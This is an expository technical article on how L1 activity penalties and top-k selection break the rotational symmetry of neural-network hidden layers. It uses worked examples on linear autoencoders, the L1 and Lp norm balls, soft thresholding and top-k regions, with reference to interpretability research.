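# Why L1 penalties and top-k selection break the rotational symmetry of hidden layers

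## When a hidden layer can be rotated without changing the network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For each input, every neuron in a hidden layer produces one number, its activation, and the list of these activations is the hidden vector, h.

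If only linear maps act on a hidden vector, one can rotate the vector, rotate the next layer's weights to match, and get different neurons but exactly the same outputs. In many layers, single neurons are therefore no better places to look for what the network has learned than any other directions in the hidden space. This matters because people often start studying a trained network by collecting the inputs that make one neuron highly active and looking for what those inputs have in common. L1 activity penalties and top-k selection, which engineers commonly use to make hidden vectors sparse (mostly zero), remove the freedom to rotate because they act on individual coordinates. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute activations to the loss, which training minimises. Top-k selection keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

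### Two neurons and a rotation

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and its activations h are (5, 0) for input A and (0, 5) for input B. The first neuron then looks like a detector for A and the second like a detector for B. If the next layer has a single output with weights (2, 1), that output is 2·5 + 1·0 = 10 for A and 2·0 + 1·5 = 5 for B.

Now turn the hidden space by about 53 degrees, replacing (h₁, h₂) with

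(0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂).

The hidden vector for A becomes (3, 4) and the one for B becomes (−4, 3). Both still have length 5, and they are still at right angles. Rotating the output weights in the same way gives (0.4, 2.2). The output for A is now 0.4·3 + 2.2·4 = 10, and the output for B is 0.4·(−4) + 2.2·3 = 5, as before. However, each neuron now responds to both inputs instead of detecting just one.

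Here a rotation means any linear map that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. Its matrix O satisfies OᵀO = I, where Oᵀ is the transpose of O and I is the identity matrix. If the next layer has matrix V, replacing V with VOᵀ compensates for rotating h to Oh, because (VOᵀ)(Oh) = Vh for every h. A layer has rotational symmetry when the loss stays the same under every such rotation, as long as the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match.

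The same rotation affects both the L1 penalty and top-k selection. For input A, it raises the sum of absolute activations from 5 to 7. Top-k selection with k = 1 loses nothing from (5, 0) but discards the 3 from (3, 4).

### How much freedom a linear autoencoder has

The cleanest place to study this is the linear autoencoder, a network that encodes an input x as h = W₁x and reconstructs it as W₂h, with no nonlinearity anywhere. Training makes the squared reconstruction error small. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, start from one line of algebra. For any invertible matrix G,

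(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x.

The error depends only on the product W₂W₁, so any G can be inserted between encoder and decoder as long as the decoder undoes it. Besides rotating the hidden space, G may stretch or shear it. With k hidden neurons, the best product projects the data onto their top k principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Training can find the space those directions span, but the error is the same for every choice of coordinates inside that space.

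It was a surprise to Kunin and colleagues, then, when Plaut reported in 2018 that a trained linear autoencoder does yield the principal directions themselves. The explanation turned up in the code, which included a routine L2 penalty on the weights:

μ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W and μ sets the strength. Stretching now costs something. With a single hidden neuron, the weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 have squares summing to 2, while w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½ have the same product and squares summing to 4.25. Rotation remains free, because ‖OW₁‖² = tr(W₁ᵀOᵀOW₁) = ‖W₁‖², and likewise for the decoder (tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries). In the language of symmetry groups, the penalty cuts the group of all invertible k × k matrices down to the group of orthogonal ones.

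The penalty removes only about half of this freedom when the hidden layer is large. At a minimum that uses all k hidden neurons, the weights of the plain autoencoder can move in k² independent directions without changing the loss, and those of the penalised autoencoder can move in k(k − 1)/2. With two neurons, the count falls from four to one, leaving only the angle of rotation. With a hundred neurons, it falls from 10,000 to 4,950.

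The formula for the penalised minimum shows where the surviving freedom sits. When the data's singular values (their spreads along the principal directions) are all different, and large enough to survive the penalty, Kunin and colleagues prove that

W₂ = U(I − μΣ⁻²)^½Oᵀ and W₁ = W₂ᵀ,

where the columns of U are the principal directions, Σ holds the singular values, and O is any rotation at all. A further calculation on the trained decoder, a singular value decomposition, recovers U. They checked this on images of handwritten digits with nine hidden neurons: the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions when the L2 penalty applied to both weight matrices separately, and failed to match without it. But the neurons themselves still come out scrambled by O. An L2 penalty on the weights makes the principal directions recoverable, and it gives no reason to read anything into neuron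 number seven.

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes the same symmetries in deeper chains of linear layers. Each hidden layer can be transformed by its own invertible matrix, which must be a rotation if the penalty is applied.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of directions along which one reads off coordinates, and the neurons supply the default one. The term "privileged basis" comes from interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with its dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Their main example of a space without a privileged basis was the residual stream of a transformer, the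 architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to through linear maps. Rotating it doesn't change the network if all the matrices that read from or add to it are rotated to match, so they saw little reason to examine its coordinates individually.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a privileged basis usually comes from a nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces each negative coordinate with zero. If we add a ReLU after the two-neuron layer above, it leaves input B's h = (0, 5) unchanged in the original coordinates, and the output is 5. In the rotated coordinates, B has (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3), and the rotated weights give 6.6. No compensating rotation of the next layer can correct this for all inputs, because ReLU has already discarded the −4.

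From here on, a privileged basis means a set of directions in the hidden space that the architecture, the loss or the training rule treats differently from all others. This is a little broader than a definition confined to architecture, which would miss an L1 penalty because the penalty belongs to the loss. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, likewise counts regularisers, optimisers and initialisation among the possible sources. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) offers "distinguished directions" as another name. The definition also leaves out the word "encourages", because it shouldn't assume that special treatment has any effect on the features.

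Without a privileged basis, individual neurons have no stable meaning. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a practical consequence in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. Two linear autoencoders can differ by a rotation and reconstruct their data identically, even though information held in one coordinate of the first is spread over many coordinates of the second. A linear classifier that reads the whole hidden vector performs equally well on both, but one restricted to a few coordinates may not. They saw this pattern when they repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output and refitted a sparse autoencoder to it (a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long, mostly zero list of features). Classifiers that used the full list recovered, while those that used only the top few entries stayed worse. A rotation could produce this result, but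 that doesn't establish that one occurred inside the model.

Even when a layer has a privileged basis, its features often fail to line up with it, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis, and treats having such a basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Sometimes, though, neurons are good units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which do have an activation function, are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders provide.

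### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that L1 penalties and top-k selection break rotational symmetry can mean several things, which are worth separating because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

1. **Is the device itself unchanged by rotation?** This is a matter for proof. It concerns the penalty or the selection rule as a mathematical function, before any data come in. One counterexample is enough to refute full symmetry; finding exactly which rotations survive takes a geometric argument.
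2. **Does the expected loss on given data vary with the rotation?** If one knows the distribution that generates the data, one can calculate this exactly. The answer is a number, the loss gap between rotations: the expected loss at the worst rotation minus that at the best. In a language model nobody knows the distribution, but one can rotate the activations of a trained model before applying the device and measure how much the loss changes.
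3. **Does training reach the cheapest rotation?** Here one has to train something. Small networks, such as the autoencoder with a penalty on its activations in *Incidental polysemanticity*, allow a direct comparison between what training found and what was there to find. Language models show whether anything similar survives at scale, with much less control over the alternatives.

A nonlinearity can treat the neuron axes differently from other directions even when the data give no reason to prefer one rotation of the hidden code over another. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with inputs on a circle and four ReLU neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. If all four preferred directions rotate together by any angle, a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers every input perfectly.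 At one angle, each of the four inputs at the compass points activates a single neuron, and after a further 45-degree rotation, each activates two neurons equally. ReLU is not symmetric under rotation, but both codes have the same reconstruction error.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, and is more troublesome for anyone interpreting experiments. Activations can align with the axes even when the layer can be rotated without changing the network. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values, though in theory no coordinate had a special role. They altered the normalisation step so that the model's computation should be fully symmetric, and found that randomly rotating the trained weights barely changed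 the test loss of about 3.02. Yet the unrotated model's activations were still strongly aligned with the axes. They measured this alignment using kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions, but it was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 once they rotated the activations.

They thought the most likely cause was Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. They ruled out several other explanations but did not prove this one. Caples, commenting on follow-up work, contrasts Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike, and notes that a network is very unlikely to start out aligned with the axes by chance. So when a network trained with an L1 penalty ends up aligned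 with its neurons, the penalty may not be the cause. Testing this requires training the same network without the penalty, or using an optimiser that doesn't favour the axes.

Bird ran a better-controlled test. He trained small image autoencoders by gradient descent with momentum, without regularisation or normalisation, and applied the activation function along directions other than the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered around the directions he had chosen and not around the neuron axes. The alignment moved with the privileged basis, which is direct evidence that the basis affects what training produces. A penalty may not have the same effect. If the loss differs only slightly between rotations, the hidden layer may rotate towards the lowest-loss position so slowly that training stops before it gets there.

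### Two sources with no preferred direction in their covariance

One small data set is enough to compare the devices. Let the input be x = (s₁, s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are independent sources. Each source is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it equals +1/√p or −1/√p with equal chance. Its mean is zero and its variance is p · (1/p) = 1 for any p. Since the sources are independent, their covariance matrix is the identity I, and a rotation O leaves it unchanged because OIOᵀ = I.

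The squared error of a linear network depends on the data only through such second moments, as Ladewig and colleagues note for linear networks in general. With two hidden neurons, the plain autoencoder reconstructs this input perfectly for every invertible W₁. Add the L2 penalty, with μ below 1, and the expected loss becomes

‖I − W₂W₁‖² + μ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

Its minimum is 2μ(2 − μ), which the network attains at W₁ = √(1 − μ)·O and W₂ = W₁ᵀ for every rotation O. At μ = 0.1, the minimum is 0.38 at every angle. The principal directions can't be read off the decoder here either, because its two singular values are equal and any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as its singular vectors.

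But the data are far from rotationally symmetric. When p = 0.1, a nonzero source equals about ±3.16. Both sources are zero in 81% of draws, exactly one is nonzero in 18%, and both are nonzero in 1%, so about 95% of the points away from the origin lie exactly on one of the two axes. A 45-degree rotation moves a point at (3.16, 0) to (2.24, 2.24), which takes two active neurons to represent instead of one. Two independent Gaussian variables with the same covariance would have the same distribution after any rotation. At the other extreme, p = 1, every draw is one of the four points (±1, ±1), and none lies on an axis.

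## The symmetries of the L1 ball and the L2 ball

Rotating the point (3.16, 0) by 45 degrees to (2.24, 2.24) keeps its length at 3.16 but raises the sum of its absolute activations from 3.16 to 4.47. Length is the L2 norm, ‖h‖₂ = √(h₁² + … + hₙ²), and the sum of absolute activations is the L1 norm, ‖h‖₁ = |h₁| + … + |hₙ|. The ball of a norm is the set of all vectors whose norm is at most 1. A vector's norm is the factor by which the ball must be scaled for its surface to reach that vector, so a linear map preserves the norm if and only if it maps the ball onto itself. We can therefore find the symmetries of a penalty from the shape of its ball.

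With two neurons, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With three neurons, the L2 ball is a round ball and the L1 ball is a regular octahedron. The octahedron has six corners, two on each axis, and eight triangular faces, one for each combination of signs. In n dimensions, the L1 ball has 2n corners and 2ⁿ flat faces.

A disc looks the same after any rotation about its centre. The square has only eight symmetries: the identity, rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections in four lines. MacArthur and Zhu (2023), in *Classifying Isometries*, find the same eight without assuming that the map is linear. They measure the distance between two points by the L1 norm of their difference. The corners are then the only four points on the edge of the square that, taken in order around it, each lie at distance 2 from the next.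 A map that fixes the origin and preserves L1 distances must permute these corners, and their images determine the rest of the map.

### Which rotations survive

In any number of dimensions, the only rotations that preserve the L1 norm are the signed permutations. These are the matrices with exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, equal to 1 or −1. They reorder the activations and flip some signs, which leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged.

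Let O be a rotation that preserves the L1 norm, and let eⱼ be the coordinate vector with 1 in place j and 0 everywhere else. Then v = Oeⱼ is column j of O. Its L2 norm is 1 because O preserves lengths, and its L1 norm is 1 by assumption. But squaring the L1 norm gives

‖v‖₁² = ‖v‖₂² + (the sum of |vᵢ||vₖ| over all i ≠ k).

If both norms are 1, the sum on the right is zero. None of its terms is negative, so each is zero, and v has only one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. The columns of a rotation are perpendicular, so no two have their nonzero entry in the same row, and O is therefore a signed permutation.

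The same identity shows that the L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm. Any rotation that isn't a signed permutation therefore raises the L1 norm of at least one coordinate vector. It also lowers the L1 norm of some other vector, since its inverse isn't a signed permutation either. No rotation lowers the L1 norm of every hidden vector, and which rotation gives the lowest average L1 norm depends on the data. In the two-source example with p = 1, the 45-degree rotation takes (1, 1) to (0, 1.41), and the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41.

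The theorem is about maps that preserve the L1 norm of every vector. A single vector can keep its L1 norm under many other rotations. For example, as (1, 2, 3) rotates about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1), its coordinates stay positive and always add up to 6, so its L1 norm remains 6. The vector moves within one face of an enlarged octahedron. But a 60-degree rotation about the same line takes (1, 0, 0) to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which raises its L1 norm from 1 to 5/3.

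The L1 norm is preserved by 2ⁿn! signed permutations, since there are n! orders for the coordinates and 2ⁿ choices of sign. That makes 8 for two neurons, 48 for three and 3,715,891,200 for ten. Each is isolated from the others, so no slight rotation preserves the L1 norm. The rotations that preserve the L2 norm form a continuous family, with the same n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom as the penalised linear autoencoder, or 45 for ten neurons. The freedom that an L1 penalty leaves is also harmless for anyone studying single neurons. A signed permutation may move the detector for input A from neuron 3 to neuron 8, or make it respond with −5 instead of 5, but it never spreads the detector over several neurons.

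### How far the L1 norm varies with direction

For two neurons, a vector of length 1 at angle θ to the first axis has L1 norm |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1 on an axis and rises to √2, about 1.41, on a diagonal. In n dimensions, the norm is still 1 on an axis. The diagonal vector whose entries all equal 1/√n has L1 norm n · (1/√n) = √n, the largest possible for a vector of length 1. With 1,000 neurons, this is about 31.6.

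A random direction is much closer to the diagonal than to an axis. When n is large, each coordinate of a random unit vector behaves roughly like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1/√n, whose average absolute value is √(2/π)/√n. The L1 norm adds up n of these absolute values, so its average is about √(2n/π), or 25.2 for 1,000 neurons. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error in this approximation shrinks like 1/√n. The L1 norm also varies little around its average, with a standard deviation that approaches √(1 − 3/π), about 0.21, as n grows.

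In *L1 versus L2 Clustering*, Gravin and Jia (2026) use such estimates to compare groupings of data points under the two norms. They rotate the data at random, which changes the L1 distances but not the L2 distances. By one of the bounds they use, a random rotation reduces the L1 norm of a unit vector in n dimensions to √n/t or less with probability at most (e/t)ⁿ, where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 neurons and an L1 norm of 10, that probability is below 10⁻⁶⁵. Most rotations therefore give a vector almost the same L1 norm, and the norm is much smaller only for the tiny fraction of rotations that put most of the vector's length on relatively few axes. This also supports Caples's remark that networks don't start out aligned with the axes by chance.

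### Symmetry breaking without corners

The L1 norm lacks full rotational symmetry because its ball isn't round. The ball's corners matter for other reasons, but any norm whose ball isn't round lacks this symmetry, even if the ball has no corners.

The Lp norms make this clear. For p ≥ 1, the Lp norm is

‖h‖ₚ = (|h₁|ᵖ + … + |hₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and as p grows without limit it tends to the largest absolute activation. For every p other than 2, the linear maps from n dimensions to n dimensions that preserve the Lp norm are exactly the signed permutations. One might have expected the group of symmetries to grow gradually as p approaches 2. In fact, as the blog post *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* points out, it stays the same until p reaches 2, where all the rotations appear at once. The post credits the general result to papers by Chang and Li (1992) and Li and So (1994).

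*Ranges of Extremal Processes and Heavy-Tailed Random Walks* (2025) gives a short proof of a related theorem, for infinite sequences, that goes back to Lamperti in 1958. The proof also explains what is special about 2. It turns on the quantity

|a + b|ᵖ + |a − b|ᵖ − 2|a|ᵖ − 2|b|ᵖ.

The expression |a + b|ᵖ + |a − b|ᵖ − 2|a|ᵖ − 2|b|ᵖ is zero for all a and b when p = 2. It equals −2 times the smaller of |a| and |b| when p = 1, and 12a²b² when p = 4. It is never positive for p below 2 and never negative for p above 2, and for these p it is zero only if a or b is zero. Suppose an n × n matrix U preserves the Lp norm for some p other than 2, and let u and v be two of its columns. Since U maps coordinate vectors to its columns, ‖u + v‖ₚᵖ + ‖u − v‖ₚᵖ = 4 and 2‖u‖ₚᵖ + 2‖v‖ₚᵖ = 4, as for two coordinate vectors. Summing the expression over the rows, with a and b the entries of u and v, therefore gives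 zero. All the terms have the same sign, so each is zero, and no row has a nonzero entry in both columns. Each of the n rows of U thus has at most one nonzero entry, and each of the n columns has at least one, so every column has exactly one.

This proof never assumes that U is a rotation, so it also rules out stretches and shears, which a plain linear autoencoder allows too. But the result can fail for layers whose activations are never negative, such as those that follow a ReLU, because U then only has to preserve the L1 norm of vectors without negative entries. Stochastic matrices, which a reader asks about in the comments under the blog post, do this because their entries are nonnegative and their columns sum to 1. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix filled with ½ takes (1, 0) to (½, ½), though it takes (1, −1) to zero. The earlier proof for rotations still holds for these layers, because it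 tests only coordinate vectors, which have no negative entries.

Penalising a norm without full rotational symmetry may also push hidden vectors away from the axes. The diagonal unit vector in n dimensions has Lp norm n^(1/p − 1/2), which is above 1 when p is below 2 and below 1 when p is above 2. With two neurons, the sum of fourth powers is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and only ½ for (0.71, 0.71). The L4 ball is a square with bulging sides and rounded corners that point along the diagonals, so at a fixed length, an L4 penalty pushes hidden vectors away from the axes. This happens because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, while 0 and 1 stay the same. *Sparse Approximate Factor Estimation for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) uses this fact in an argument about Lp symmetries.

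Rewarding the sum of fourth powers instead of penalising it reverses the preference. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the fourth powers of the entries of an n × n rotation matrix add up to between 1 and n, and reach n only at signed permutations. The paper's algorithm cubes every entry of a rotation matrix, replaces the result with the nearest rotation, and repeats. In its worked example, a random 3 × 3 rotation quickly becomes a signed permutation. The sum of fourth powers is smooth everywhere, so this procedure finds the axes without relying on corners. The sum is also closely related to the kurtosis that Elhage and colleagues measured.

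### What the corners add

An L1 penalty can make coordinates exactly zero because the L1 ball has corners. *Nonsmoothness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the L1 norm is differentiable except where at least one coordinate is zero. On the octahedron, these points make up the edges and corners.

To see what happens there, consider one activation z that would equal a if there were no penalty, and minimise

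½(z − a)² + λ|z|.

For positive z the slope of |z| is 1, and for negative z it is −1. At zero the slope jumps, and the usual condition that the derivative be zero no longer makes sense. Its replacement uses subgradients, the slopes of all straight lines that touch a graph at a point without rising above it anywhere. For |z| at zero, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1, as *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) explains. The point z = 0 is the minimum if one of those slopes, multiplied by λ, balances the pull of a from the squared error, and this is possible whenever |a| ≤ λ. The full solution is

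z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

This operation, called soft thresholding, sets every value within λ of zero to exactly zero and moves the rest towards zero by λ. A smooth penalty with zero slope at z = 0 can't set a nonzero a to exactly zero, because a zero slope can't balance even a tiny a. The table compares four penalties at λ = 0.5.

| Penalty on each activation | Do all rotations preserve the total? | Does the slope jump at zero? | 2 becomes | 0.3 becomes |
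|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ\|z\| (L1) | No | Yes | 1.50 | 0 |
| (λ/2)z² (squared L2) | Yes | No | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| (λ/4)z⁴ (L4) | No | No | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| λ · 0.1 · log cosh(z/0.1) (smoothed L1) | No | No | 1.50 | 0.054 |

The L4 penalty cuts the large activation by 0.82 and the small one by only about 0.01, which brings their sizes closer together. The L1 penalty reduces both by the same amount until the small one reaches zero.

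A penalty can have both a corner and full rotational symmetry. The unsquared L2 norm has both, since its only corner is at the origin. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the matching operation, block soft thresholding, which shortens the whole vector by λ, or sets it to zero if its length is less than λ. With λ = 1, it turns (5, 0) into (4, 0) and (3, 4) into (2.4, 3.2). The same rotation of about 53 degrees takes the first input to the second and the first output to the second. Ordinary soft thresholding also turns (5, 0) into (4, 0), but it turns (3, 4) into (2, 3), which has a different length, so no rotation relates the two outputs. The unsquared L2 norm creates zeros only by setting all the neurons it covers to zero together. Block penalties apply it to groups of neurons.

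### Rounding off the corners

Optimisation is easier when slopes don't jump, so researchers often replace |z| with a smooth approximation. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, use

μ log cosh(z/μ),

where μ sets the width of the rounded part (it has nothing to do with the weight penalty in the previous section). For |z| much larger than μ, this is close to |z| minus a constant. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015) gives its slope, tanh(z/μ), and its curvature, which is 1/μ at zero. Close to zero the function is therefore approximately z²/(2μ), and adding this up over the neurons gives ‖h‖₂²/(2μ), which every rotation preserves.

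A smoothed L1 penalty is thus nearly round when all the activations are small compared with μ. Its preference for the axes shows up only in the next term of the expansion:

μ log cosh(z/μ) = z²/(2μ) − z⁴/(12μ³) + …

Because of the minus sign, larger fourth powers reduce the penalty, so among vectors of the same length it is smallest on the axes, as the L1 norm is. With two neurons, the penalty on a diagonal vector of length 0.1μ is only 0.08% larger than on an axis vector of the same length. The difference is 7% at length μ and 37% at length 10μ, approaching the 41% of the true L1 norm. The exact symmetries are still just the signed permutations at any μ, because a rotation that preserves the penalty for vectors of every size must preserve the fourth-power term by itself, and the theorem with p = 4 then applies. But the difference in loss between rotations can be tiny if μ is large or the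 activations have shrunk.

Rounding preserves the preference for the axes when μ is small enough. Sun and colleagues minimised the average smoothed penalty on a single coordinate, whose direction could be any point on the unit sphere. For data with sparse sources along the axes and a large enough sample, the only local minima were the axis directions, with either sign. A network with a smoothed penalty could therefore line up with its neurons and still have few activations that are exactly zero, so counting exact zeros would be a poor test of whether the symmetry is broken.

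### Ng's theorem about rotated inputs

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) applies the same geometry to input features. It studies logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum θᵀx of the features, with a penalty on the weights θ. Ng calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input by the same matrix M leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has this property. The rotated weights Mθ give the same sums on the rotated inputs and have the same length as θ, so the best weights rotate with the data. Under an L1 penalty, Mθ fits the rotated data just as well, but its penalty generally differs from that of θ.

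This greatly affects how much data an algorithm needs. If only a few of n features matter, Ng proves that logistic regression with an L1 penalty can learn well from a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of n. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, he shows that the number of examples must grow in proportion to n on some problem where the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold. The proof starts from a known hard problem, where the label depends on the position along some direction in the n-dimensional space. Rotating the data can turn that direction into the first axis. The algorithm makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so it needs just as many examples when the label depends only on the first feature.

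Ng found the same clear difference in experiments. With 100 training examples and a single relevant feature, the L1 version still had a low error rate with 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error rate approached 0.5, the rate expected from guessing.

Ng lists neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, provided the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. This invariance holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam.

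In a hidden layer, the L1 penalty applies to activations rather than weights, but the more important difference is that the axes are not fixed in advance. Ng's input features have fixed axes, and the L1 penalty helps only if the relevant information lies along a few of them. If someone rotated the data so that one relevant feature was spread evenly over 1,000, the weights would need an L1 norm about 32 times as large to express the same rule, and the advantage would be gone. In a hidden layer, the encoder's weights are trained, so the network can rotate its activations to make the penalty small, if the data allow such a rotation and training finds it.

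## Why keeping the k largest activations depends on the coordinates

Top-k selection sets all but k entries of the hidden vector to zero before passing it to the next layer, and adds nothing to the loss. Selection by value keeps the k highest entries, and selection by magnitude keeps the k entries furthest from zero. With k = 1, the vector (2, −5, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0) under the first and (0, −5, 0) under the second.

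Sparse autoencoders usually select by value, often with a ReLU that removes any negative numbers among the k. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) does the same inside a transformer. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue for selecting by magnitude, because one neuron can then represent two opposite concepts. In their example, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", which would take two neurons if selection were by value.

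A rotation O commutes with the selection T if it doesn't matter which comes first:

T(Oh) = O T(h) for every h.

Keeping the k largest activations does not generally commute with a rotation O, so the next layer cannot compensate for O by replacing its weights V with VOᵀ, as it could in a linear network. For example, take h = (3, 1) and k = 1. Selection gives (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. If we first rotate h by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 2.83). Selection then gives (0, 2.83), and rotating back gives (2, 2), with a squared error of (3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

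The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped activations, so a rotation reduces it when it moves more of the vector's squared length into the k activations that are kept. For (3, 2), the same 45-degree rotation cuts the error from 4 to 0.5. As with the L1 norm, the best rotation depends on the data.

### Which rotations commute with top-k

With n neurons and any k from 1 to n − 1, selection by magnitude commutes only with signed permutations, while selection by value commutes only with ordinary permutations. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 ordinary permutations and 1,024 times as many signed permutations.

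The proof uses the vectors that selection leaves unchanged. For selection by magnitude, these are the vectors with at most k nonzero entries. They fill the k-dimensional coordinate subspaces, one for each choice of k neurons. With three neurons and k = 2, for example, they fill the three coordinate planes. If O commutes with the selection map T and T(h) = h, then T(Oh) = O T(h) = Oh, so O takes unchanged vectors to unchanged vectors, and so does its inverse. O must therefore take each of these subspaces onto one of these subspaces. Each axis is the intersection of all the subspaces that contain it, just as two coordinate planes meet in an axis, so O takes axes to axes. Since O also preserves lengths, it is a signed permutation.

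Selection by value leaves a vector unchanged only if the vector also has no negative entries. The same argument shows that O is a signed permutation, but O can't flip any signs because it must take each coordinate vector to a vector without negative entries. For example, with k = 1, selection by value turns (3, 1) into (3, 0), but it turns (−3, 1) into (0, 1), so flipping the first entry's sign changes which neuron it keeps.

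Ties are an exception. If the k largest entries aren't unique, Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping those with the lowest indices, so even swapping two equal neurons can change which one is kept. Exact ties have probability zero for most continuous data.

The next layer might be able to compensate for a rotation with some matrix other than Oᵀ. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) study this more general possibility for activation functions that act on each coordinate separately. They look for every invertible matrix A for which applying A before the function has the same effect as applying some matrix B after it. For ReLU, A can reorder the neurons and multiply each by its own positive number.

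Their result doesn't cover top-k, which compares coordinates with each other, but a similar argument works. A small change to a dropped entry of h doesn't change T(h). If T(Oh) = B T(h), that change doesn't affect T(Oh) either, so the kept entries of Oh depend only on the k kept entries of h. This holds for every group of k neurons that T can keep, so by the same overlap argument, O must be a signed permutation. Top-k also allows less rescaling of individual neurons than ReLU does. With k = 1, multiplying the second entry of (3, 1) by 4 gives (3, 4), so top-k keeps the second entry instead of the first.

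Godfrey and colleagues also tested how well later layers can adapt. They trained a small image network, transformed the input to one of its ReLU layers, froze everything up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less when the transformation was a symmetry of ReLU than when it was a random rotation.

### Regions with a fixed selection

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes top-k as a projection that changes from region to region. Within a region, the set S of kept neurons is fixed, and selection multiplies h by P_S, a diagonal matrix with ones for the neurons in S and zeros elsewhere. P_S projects h onto the span of the k coordinate axes for those neurons.

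When neurons are selected by value, the region for a set S of k kept neurons consists of all activation vectors h in which every kept entry exceeds every dropped one. With n neurons, this condition is k(n − k) inequalities. Ten neurons with k = 3 have 120 regions, each defined by 21 inequalities. Multiplying h by a positive number preserves these inequalities, so each region is a flat-sided cone with its tip at the origin. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) calls these regions hyperpyramids.

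The boundaries lie where a kept entry and a dropped one are equal, in value or in magnitude depending on the selection rule. With two neurons and selection by magnitude, the boundaries are the two diagonals, which divide the plane into four wedges centred on the axes. A rotation or reflection that commutes with selection must map the diagonals onto themselves, and only the eight symmetries of the square from the previous section do. With selection by value, the only boundary is the line h₁ = h₂. A 180-degree rotation also maps this line onto itself, but it doesn't commute with selection because it makes the larger entry the smaller one.

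Unlike soft thresholding, top-k selection is discontinuous, so its output can jump when a small change in the activations changes which ones are largest. With k = 1, it turns (3, 2.99) into (3, 0) and (2.99, 3) into (0, 3), though the two input vectors are almost the same.

Budd and colleagues also describe the regions in the space of inputs. Suppose neuron i has encoder weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, so that its activation is wᵢ · x + bᵢ. Expanding the square shows that

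‖x − wᵢ‖² − (2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The neurons with the highest activations are therefore those whose weight vectors lie closest to x, after correcting for the bias and the length of wᵢ. If there are no biases and all the weight vectors have the same length, top-k keeps the k nearest. Rotating the hidden layer replaces these vectors with mixtures of them, which moves the boundaries between the regions.

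A fixed mask, which keeps the same k neurons for every input, commutes with far more rotations than top-k does. It commutes with any rotation that mixes the kept neurons among themselves and the dropped ones among themselves. If the mask keeps three of ten neurons, these rotations have 3 + 21 = 24 degrees of freedom, out of 45 for all rotations. Within one region, top-k is such a mask. But the mask differs between regions, so a rotation that mixes neurons 1 and 2 does not commute with top-k if top-k keeps only one of them for some input.

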